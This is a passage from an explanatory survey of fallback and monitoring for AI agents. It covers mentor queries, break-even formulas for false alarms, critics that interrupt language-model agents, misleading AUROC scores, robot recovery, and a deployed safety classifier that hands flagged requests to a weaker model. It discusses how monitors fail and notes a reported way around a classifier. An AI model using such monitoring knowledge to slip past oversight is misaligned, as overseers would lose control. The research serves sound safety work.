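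Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the regret proof for MASTER, the leading earlier detector of this kind. They calculate that MASTER would need at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes before its alarm could go off, which would take more than 440,000 years at a million episodes per second.

Detectors can also be too sensitive, especially if the environment drifts without changing which choice is best. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) reports tests of two change detectors for bandits. At settings where they caught nearly every real change in the best arm, the detectors also switched needlessly in 60% to 90% of runs with drift alone. With a stricter threshold, one of them missed half the real changes and still switched needlessly in 27% of the runs with drift alone.

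Outside simulations, DARLING's probes could also be dangerous. A robot that takes random actions for an episode on a crowded pavement could cause the kind of accident that a fallback is supposed to prevent.

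## The view that the fallback should be a mentor

An agent can learn which actions are dangerous without trying them if someone who already knows shows it what to do. On this view, the agent should act alone in familiar situations and let a mentor decide in unfamiliar ones. The mentor chooses one action, the agent records it, and the agent takes over again. If the mentor acts well, a false alarm leads to a *query*, which takes a little of the mentor's time, instead of a bad action or an abandoned run. The query also gives the agent another example to learn from.

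### Errors that no later success can repair

Bubeck and Slivkins' bandit algorithm could experiment because a bad choice did not affect later rewards. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two small environments to show what happens when a bad choice does affect them. In the first, action $a$ earns 1 point every time, but a single use of action $b$ leads to a *trap*, a state that earns nothing forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in learns nothing until it acts, and by then it may be in the trap. Every algorithm therefore has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of the two.

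Most learning theory avoids this problem. Some researchers assume that someone resets the agent after every episode, or that the agent can always return to any earlier state. Others compare the agent with the best policy only from the states it actually reaches, so a robot stuck in a ditch counts as optimal because nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) contains a similar result. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in any environment must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible.

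### Getting through every step

Plaut and colleagues build irreparable errors into the objective. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $a_t$ or queries the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

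$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t).$$

With a payoff of 99.99% at every step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is only 37%. The total regret, not just the average per step, therefore has to approach zero as $T$ grows, even while queries become rare. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

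To learn anything from a query, the agent must be able to apply the answer elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that it can *local generalization*:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Copying what the mentor did at a similar input $x'$ is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do at $x$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the difference in safety can grow as the inputs become less alike.

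Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. If an algorithm's queries become rare as $T$ grows, its regret approaches 1 on some problems, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in another.

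Suppose a run has a million steps divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. With $L=1$, that action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000. Asking more questions doesn't help in the long run, because an adversary can respond with more sections.

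### When the agent asks

The counterexample relies on a mentor whose policy can switch between two actions any number of times. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "cross if the gap in traffic is longer than so many seconds" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule crosses at a short gap and waits at a longer one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary picks the inputs freely, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

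At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored examples for the most similar input at which the mentor took that same action. If even this input is farther away than a distance $\rho$, it queries the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

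A robot that proposes to cross a road must therefore have seen the mentor cross in a similar situation, no matter how many times it has seen the mentor wait in one.

The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. For inputs described by $n$ numbers, Plaut and colleagues set $\rho = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is then of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. If we also ignore constants, then with a million steps, $n=1$ and $L=1$, the agent departs from the mentor's policy about 100 times. Each departure adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. The mentor answers about 100,000 queries, and nearly all of them are false alarms, because the agent would have chosen the same action anyway.

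### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still accomplish very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the method to Markov decision processes in which the agent also has to collect reward, nobody resets it, and there may be infinitely many states. The paper compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap, all the reward the mentor collects from then on counts against the agent.

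The proof has three steps, each of which reduces one learning problem to an easier one:

- The first starts from an algorithm that sees the mentor's action at every step, and lets it see only about $k$ randomly chosen steps. The bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of about $T/k$.
- The second adds the distance rule, so each mistake costs at most $L\rho$.
- The third leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that stand for the chance of moving to particular states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these must also reach good states nearly as often. Its regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times its total regret in the catastrophe problem.

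With a million steps and $n=1$, the method makes about 32,000 random queries and about 32 mistakes. With $\rho = 0.001$, those mistakes add up to a catastrophe regret of about 0.032, so the agent earns at most about 32,000 points less than the mentor, out of a possible million. These figures again ignore constants and logarithms. In general, both the regret and the number of queries are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so both become a negligible share of $T$ as $T$ grows.

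That can take an extremely long time, because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with examples, and the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, $n$. With $n=1$, the share of steps with a query falls to about 3% after a million steps. With $n=10$, it is still 53% after a million steps and would take about $10^{33}$ steps to reach 3%. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded demonstrations, which would spare the mentor many of the queries.

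They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two states are, but the right measure may not be the obvious one. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 millimetres, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different. The agent needs a reliable test for unfamiliar situations, even though it doesn't need to know how to represent situations in general, and nobody has a perfect test of that kind.

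### An advisor who is safe but not skilled

In these results, the agent approaches the mentor's performance but isn't guaranteed to surpass it. Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* includes an algorithm that can do much better than its mentor, called the *advisor*. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* removed an earlier version's requirement that the optimal action be the advisor's most likely choice.

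The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

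Delegation becomes rare because the agent learns something each time it delegates. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice helps to tell them apart. Because the list of hypotheses is finite, a limited number of delegations can resolve the uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.9999, rewards matter for about 10,000 steps. The number of delegations is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4} = 10$ and the regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4} = 1{,}000$.

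Kosoy measures this regret against the optimal policy. In a bandit problem where every arm is safe, even an advisor who picks arms at random meets her conditions. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do badly, but her algorithm learns to play the best arm. Her result only covers finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the bound grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. Having 100 hypotheses multiplies the bound by more than 1,000, which makes it uninformative at a horizon of 10,000 steps.

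Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models. Their agent considers only the most probable ones, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. With enough pessimism, it also almost never causes an event of a kind that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to specify these events in advance. But no computer could run this agent as defined, because the calculation is intractable.

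### When a catastrophe is already on the way

Kosoy's first condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a disaster may strike at any moment until someone prevents it, every delay destroys some long-term value. To be safe, an advisor would already have to be taking the best possible countermeasures, and such an advisor would hardly need the AI.

Kosoy therefore also studied a weaker condition. The advisor must preserve long-term value once the danger is over, but may lose value at a small rate $\delta$ per step while it lasts. If the best policy needs $M$ steps on average to end the danger, the agent's regret, as a share of the highest possible return, is of order

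$$\delta\,M^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$$

when $\delta$ is much larger than $1-\gamma$ and $M$ is much shorter than the discount horizon. In the right circumstances, this means that the agent almost certainly prevents a catastrophe that its advisor would almost certainly fail to prevent.

Her example works like a combination lock. The danger ends when someone enters the right code of $m$ binary digits, a wrong code is fatal, and every step carries a risk of $1/m^5$. The advisor nearly always recognises a wrong code and takes it back, but can search only at random. With 50 digits, a random search takes around $10^{15}$ steps, each with a risk of about 1 in 300 million, so the advisor almost certainly fails. The agent's chance of failure is at most of order $m^{-1/4}$. This bound approaches zero slowly, since halving it requires a code 16 times as long.

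The agent succeeds because it starts with a short list of candidate codes that includes the right one, and it learns which from the advisor's reactions. The advisor only judges plans. For a real danger, someone would have to supply a similar list, and the advisor would have to understand the AI's plans well enough to judge them.

### Asking after the mistake

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether agents ask for help at the right moment. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin moved, served as the mentor.

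Help improved the results, but monitors that measured how unsure the agent was about its next action mostly raised the alarm at the wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked clearly better than using these monitors, and about as well as using monitors that looked for unusual images. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all, since in training it had only needed to run to the right.

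A monitor trained directly on the new levels timed its requests for help far better than random asking did. It requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. But designers usually can't train on situations they failed to foresee. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark in which the agent also has no contact with the expert during training.

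### A mentor who is busy or wrong

One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, but that the company couldn't help so many cars at the same time.

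Waymo reported that about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If 1,000 vehicles asked for help at once and each answer took a minute, the last would wait about 14 minutes. The theorems limit the total number of queries but assume that each is answered immediately. A low average query rate doesn't prevent long waits when one event is unfamiliar to a whole fleet at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

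Outsiders can't easily tell how heavily such companies rely on their mentors. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. If a vehicle could recognise all dangerous advice, it would also have less need to ask for help.

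Mentors can also be wrong. In the theory of Plaut and colleagues, an agent with no regret may be no safer than its mentor, whose chance of avoiding catastrophe could be close to zero. They suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications that have no reliable mentor. The choices of the mentor in their theory also depend only on the current input. A driver who has been at the wheel for an hour and a remote assistant who has just joined at a blocked junction would therefore count as equally well prepared, although the assistant may have missed whatever made the situation unusual.

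Whether the mentor acts or only supervises also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to carry out by accident. This favours having the agent ask what the mentor would do rather than ask permission for its own action.

### Doing nothing instead

If no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that earns 0 if it abstains. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. It knows that acting is worthwhile at one familiar input and that rewards change gradually as inputs become less familiar.

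Some caution is essential, because an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, because it has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. Between these extremes, when inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only where a mistake would be tolerable, and its average regret approaches zero.

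An agent that abstains does not learn what reward acting would have brought, so after a false alarm it may abstain again every time it meets the same situation. If it asks a mentor instead, what it learns from the answer can prevent further false alarms in that situation.

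## The view that an alarm must pay for the interruption it causes

A query to a good mentor takes only a little of the mentor's time, but in many other systems an alarm leads to a warning, a retry or a reset, any of which can ruin a run that would have succeeded. On this view, a designer should leave the base policy alone unless there is evidence that acting on alarms improves results, and evidence that the monitor is accurate isn't enough. The argument rests on 2026 experiments in which researchers acted on the alarms of apparently accurate monitors and mostly got worse results.

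### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues use their counts of recoveries and disruptions to work out when a critic should be allowed to interrupt a language-model agent. Suppose an agent working alone fails $F$ of $N$ tasks and succeeds at the other $S$. With the critic, $C$ of the failures become successes and $B$ of the successes become failures. The share of tasks solved then changes by

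$$\frac{C-B}{N} = \frac{F}{N}\cdot\frac{C}{F} - \frac{S}{N}\cdot\frac{B}{S} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, $r = C/F$ is the *recovery rate*, and $d_{\text{dis}} = B/S$ is the *disruption rate*. (Vasudev and colleagues write the disruption rate as plain $d$, which here means the detection rate.) Interrupting the agent raises the success rate only if

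$$p > \frac{d_{\text{dis}}}{r + d_{\text{dis}}}.$$

If the critic turns 20% of failures into successes and 20% of successes into failures, it helps only agents that fail more than half the time. If it still fixes 20% of failures but turns only 5% of successes into failures, it helps any agent that fails more than 20% of the time.

Both rates depend on the response as well as the monitor. The recovery rate is roughly the detection rate times the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run. The disruption rate is roughly the false-alarm rate times the chance that an interruption ruins a good one. A better monitor improves only the first factor in each product. Substituting these products into the condition gives the break-even formula from the thousand-run example.

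### An accurate critic that lowered success rates

The critic was a small language model with 600 million parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on runs from two benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, and GAIA, which sets research tasks for AI assistants. They also tested it on a third, ALFWorld, which simulates household chores.

The critic's *AUROC* was 0.94 on unseen tasks from the first two benchmarks. AUROC, a common measure of monitors, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

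The critic raised an alarm when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, up to three times per run. Each alarm triggered either a rollback, which undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or a written warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic, followed by the change in percentage points under the best of these four variants.

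| Agent | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, −2.3 | 18.9%, −4.4 | 5.8%, +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 0.0 | 34.4%, −3.3 | 14.7%, +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, −25.5 | 46.7%, −30.0 | 16.1%, +0.5 |

MiniMax lost about 26 to 30 points even under the variant that harmed it least. On ALFWorld, only Qwen's 2.8-point gain was clearly more than chance, and Vasudev and colleagues treat even that as evidence that the effect is positive rather than as a precise estimate of its size.

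All the disruptions on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. One agent had the answer at once when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic interrupted it. The agent then began a search, the critic interrupted again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 3.3% of its HotPotQA runs without the critic and 46.1% with it.

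The critic's timing added little. Qwen solved 51% of the HotPotQA questions when the critic triggered rollbacks, 49% when rollbacks came at random moments at the same rate, and 57% without rollbacks. No alarm threshold the researchers tried brought accuracy back to 57%. A critic 23 times as large was no better at predicting failure, probably because the training data were too limited.

### Testing the response before using it

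Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before letting a critic interrupt an agent. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so interruptions should help when the failure rate is above $0.56/(0.12+0.56)$, or about 82%. Qwen's failure rate was above this threshold, and interruptions did help in the full test.

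But if the agent rarely succeeds at a task, a pilot yields few successes to disrupt. The published percentages fit three attempts at each task and 16 successes in 150 runs, with the critic disrupting 9 of those successes. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could easily be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Even if the recovery rate were exactly 12%, the threshold could then be anywhere from about 73% to 87%.

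Chance also inflates the recovery and disruption rates. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, two independent sets of runs would show both rates at about 50%, even if the critic never interrupted. Lucky and unlucky changes cancel on average, so this doesn't bias the net change in success, but the inflated rates make a threshold measured on one set of tasks less reliable for another.

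### How much a perfect critic could add

To see how much improving prediction could help, Vasudev and colleagues calculated what would happen if the critic interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail. There would then be no disruptions, and the gain would be $p\,r$. On HotPotQA, that gain would be 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax.

The paper gives this ceiling as "3–8" points in one place and "4 to 8" in another, but the calculated values run from 4.0 to 7.7. Its figure of 1 to 3 points refers to the gains measured on ALFWorld, under favourable conditions. The ceiling is low because the agents responded poorly to these rollbacks. Dividing the ceiling values by the failure rates shows that a perfectly timed critic would have rescued only about 11% to 18% of failing runs.

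Letting the agent finish two attempts and choosing the better one has a larger potential gain. With a perfect judge, the gains would be 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points for the three agents, although the paper's text gives a range of 11 to 17. This method never interrupts a good run, but it requires a second attempt and a reliable judge. In a small trial on tasks where one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the critic picked the right attempt in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

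### How AUROC can reward knowing which tasks are hard

A monitor can achieve a high AUROC without learning anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignored the runs and always gave the easier task a risk of 0.1 and the harder one 0.9 would still have a high AUROC.

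Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder task and the success on the easier one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and their scores tie, so each pair counts as half. The monitor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$, although its scores don't distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task.

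Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs in their benchmark data compared different tasks or different agents. Scoring each run only by how often the same agent had failed the same task on other attempts gave an AUROC of up to 0.945. Such a score gets 0.5 on *within-task AUROC*, which compares only runs of the same task by the same agent.

Early in a run, the monitors tested had a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, abandoning runs that looked likely to fail helped on one set of programming tasks only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. On another set, even perfect prediction didn't help at the smaller budgets.

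Knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful for deciding what to attempt. With a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), an agent solved 162 tasks when it favoured those it was likely to solve with few tokens, but only 53 when it gave every task a turn.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues list Vasudev and colleagues' critic among the monitors that were evaluated on a mix of tasks. In the critic's training data, every step of a failed run was also labelled a failure, so the critic may have learned partly to recognise hard questions. That would help explain why its rollbacks did little better than random ones.

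### Replaying the moment of an alarm

Comparing whole runs shows whether a critic helps on average, but not what would have happened without a particular alarm. In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues investigated this for two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. They saved a state every eight or ten steps and ran several copies forward from many of these states, adding small random errors to the arm's movements. They then counted how many copies finished the task before the original 220-step limit. In total, they simulated 128,340 such continuations.

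Their *recoverability horizon* is the last saved state from which some available response still has a good enough chance of success. Their main criterion was an estimated chance of at least 50%. The horizon depends on the available responses as well as the robot's situation, so a better recovery manoeuvre can move it to a later state.

One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 attempts on a set of tabletop tasks with added disturbances. If the robot could only carry on as before, 14 of those attempts had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44. The researchers then added a scripted manoeuvre in which the arm freezes, lowers and releases any object it seems to be holding, and retreats. With both options available, 34 attempts had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 64.

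The same manoeuvre did harm elsewhere. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding larger errors to its movements, using the manoeuvre instead of carrying on reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. With still larger errors, it reduced the number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time. On failed attempts at the disturbed tasks, its alarm came at step 133 on average, long after the median horizon. A late alarm alone doesn't show that a monitor is bad, because in the OpenVLA-OFT tests even an alarm at a random moment came after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures.

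### The price of an unnecessary reset

After the horizon, an alarm can still save time if the operator stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms this saving can justify. They measure costs in resets and set the cost per step, $c$, so that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset.

A failed attempt leads to a reset anyway, so catching it early saves only the remaining steps. If failed attempts last $T_f$ steps on average and the monitor catches them at step $t_d$, each detection saves

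$$G = c\,(T_f - t_d).$$

A false alarm on a good run costs more. The operator has to pay for a reset, worth 1, and for a new start. That start costs $C_{\text{never}}$ on average until the task is done, including any further failures and resets. (This is the cost with no monitor, but at the break-even point the cost with the monitor is the same.) The operator also saves the steps the interrupted run still needed. If false alarms come at step $t_{\text{fa}}$ on average, in runs that would have lasted $T_s$ steps, the loss is

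$$L = 1 + C_{\text{never}} - c\,(T_s - t_{\text{fa}}).$$

With these values, the earlier formula for the break-even false-alarm rate becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1 + C_{\text{never}} - c\,(T_s-t_{\text{fa}})}.$$

For OpenVLA-OFT on the disturbed tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor that watched for a stalled arm caught 87.9% of those failures. A detection saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost $1 + 0.297 - 0.056$, or about 1.24 resets, nearly fourteen times as much. The break-even rate is therefore

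$$f^* = \frac{0.137 \times 0.879 \times 0.090}{0.863 \times 1.241} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The researchers set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms added an average of 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of about 28%. For the other model, π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. The rate within each range depends on when the false alarms came and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

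These rates depend heavily on how a reset is weighted against an attempt. If a typical successful attempt counted for half a reset instead of a tenth, the same formula would give the stalled-arm monitor a break-even rate of about 4% for OpenVLA-OFT, and its actual rate would still be above that. Every simulated failure was a run that reached the time limit, and none damaged anything. A real robot that breaks something when it fails would gain much more from an early stop.

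### Good detection scores and bad decisions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also compared ordinary ways of judging a monitor with its effect on cost. They applied five measures of detection and timing to each of 15 combinations of a real monitor and a set of test runs, and 61 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. None of the 15 combinations passed a check of whether stopping and resetting at the alarms cost less than never intervening. The measures overlap and some combinations share test runs, so the 75 verdicts are not independent.

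The detection scores were misleading partly because every failure lasted 220 steps. A score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The stalled-arm monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 on the early part alone. On OpenVLA-OFT's disturbed tasks, stopping every unfinished run at step 168 without watching the robot cost almost the same as never intervening, and much less than acting on this monitor's alarms.

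Some alarms were worth the interruption when failures were more common. In three of six tests of one type of monitor on the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, stopping at the alarms produced a net saving. The largest saving, about 0.04 resets per completed task, came in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

### A better response to the same alarms

None of this contradicts the result that false alarms are harmless when the fallback is optimal. A reset throws away a run's progress, and a warning gives a confused agent little useful information. Both are far from an optimal fallback, so the experiments may be better evidence about bad responses than about switching.

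Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues partly support this reply. With the same alarms, replacing the reset with the scripted manoeuvre cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But even with the manoeuvre, no monitor clearly beat never intervening on either model's disturbed tasks. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

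Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Calibration Is Not Control* by changing what the monitor learns to predict. They returned language-model agents to the same point in a run and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Their *intervention advantage* is the expected result of handing over minus that of continuing. It corresponds to $V^\varphi(h_\tau) - V^\pi(h_\tau)$, the gain from switching at an alarm.

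Risk of failure is a poor substitute for this difference. On ALFWorld, when the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. An agent that is stuck and one that has made the task impossible both have a high risk of failure, but the first may need an expert and the second should stop. Making the risk estimates more accurate on average doesn't help if the two cases still get the same score.

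Zhang and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical controllers, one to predict failure and the other to predict the result of handing over. The average shortfall from the best available action was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second. In those tests, control passed to an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, it passed to GPT-5.4, a stronger language model. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while the one that relied on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

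This training requires an environment where researchers can return to the same state, and the gains depend on a response that can rescue runs. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks where the only response was to have the same model check its own answer.

### Conversations passed to another model

A widely used AI system already switches to a fallback that can do most of the same work. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with automatic classifiers that look for requests related to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers guard against misuse by users, so the switch is meant to limit harm rather than improve the answer.

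Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. The rate was much higher for ordinary medical questions of the kind people type into search engines. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 of these questions during the launch week. Fable 5 passed 243 of them (48.6%) to the fallback, including 88.9% of those about cancer. Most sessions don't involve medicine, so a low average can hide a very high false-alarm rate for one group of users.

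Under the break-even formula, a company might accept this because the loss $L$ from a false alarm is small if the fallback still gives a good answer, while the gain $G$ from stopping someone who is developing a biological weapon could be enormous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it introduced a more precise classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

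False alarms still make a system less useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks a reported way around the safeguards but also flags more harmless programming requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 then scored 54.8% on a software-engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than at launch. The flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3%.

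The switch also lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If they do, the flagged text may trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the request or send it to the weaker model themselves.

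Calculating a break-even rate for this system requires knowing how often people make dangerous requests and how much more harm Fable 5 could help them do than the fallback could. That difference may grow as the main model becomes more capable, which would justify more false alarms. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater cybersecurity abilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more easily than those of Opus 5, which is less capable.

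## How fast a bad history can be told from a good one

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, independently of each other, raises a false alarm in 63% of good runs of 1,000 steps. Reducing that to a few percent of runs requires stronger evidence than a single observation almost ever provides, so the monitor has to combine evidence from many steps, while any real fault continues to do damage.

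The five views differ partly over how long it takes to tell a bad history from a good one. If faults show within a few steps, a designer can keep both false alarms and damage low, and even a mediocre fallback may be worth having. If faults take hundreds of steps to show, the designer has to accept more damage or more false alarms, and the quality of the fallback matters much more.

### Weighing the evidence

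Suppose the delivery robot's network makes an error (an implausible steering command) on 1% of steps when the lens is clean and on 5% when it is smeared, and that the steps are independent. The *likelihood ratio* of a history is its probability if the lens is smeared divided by its probability if the lens is clean. Each error multiplies the ratio by 5, and each step without an error multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. One error is weak evidence of a smeared lens, since 39 steps without an error cancel it out.

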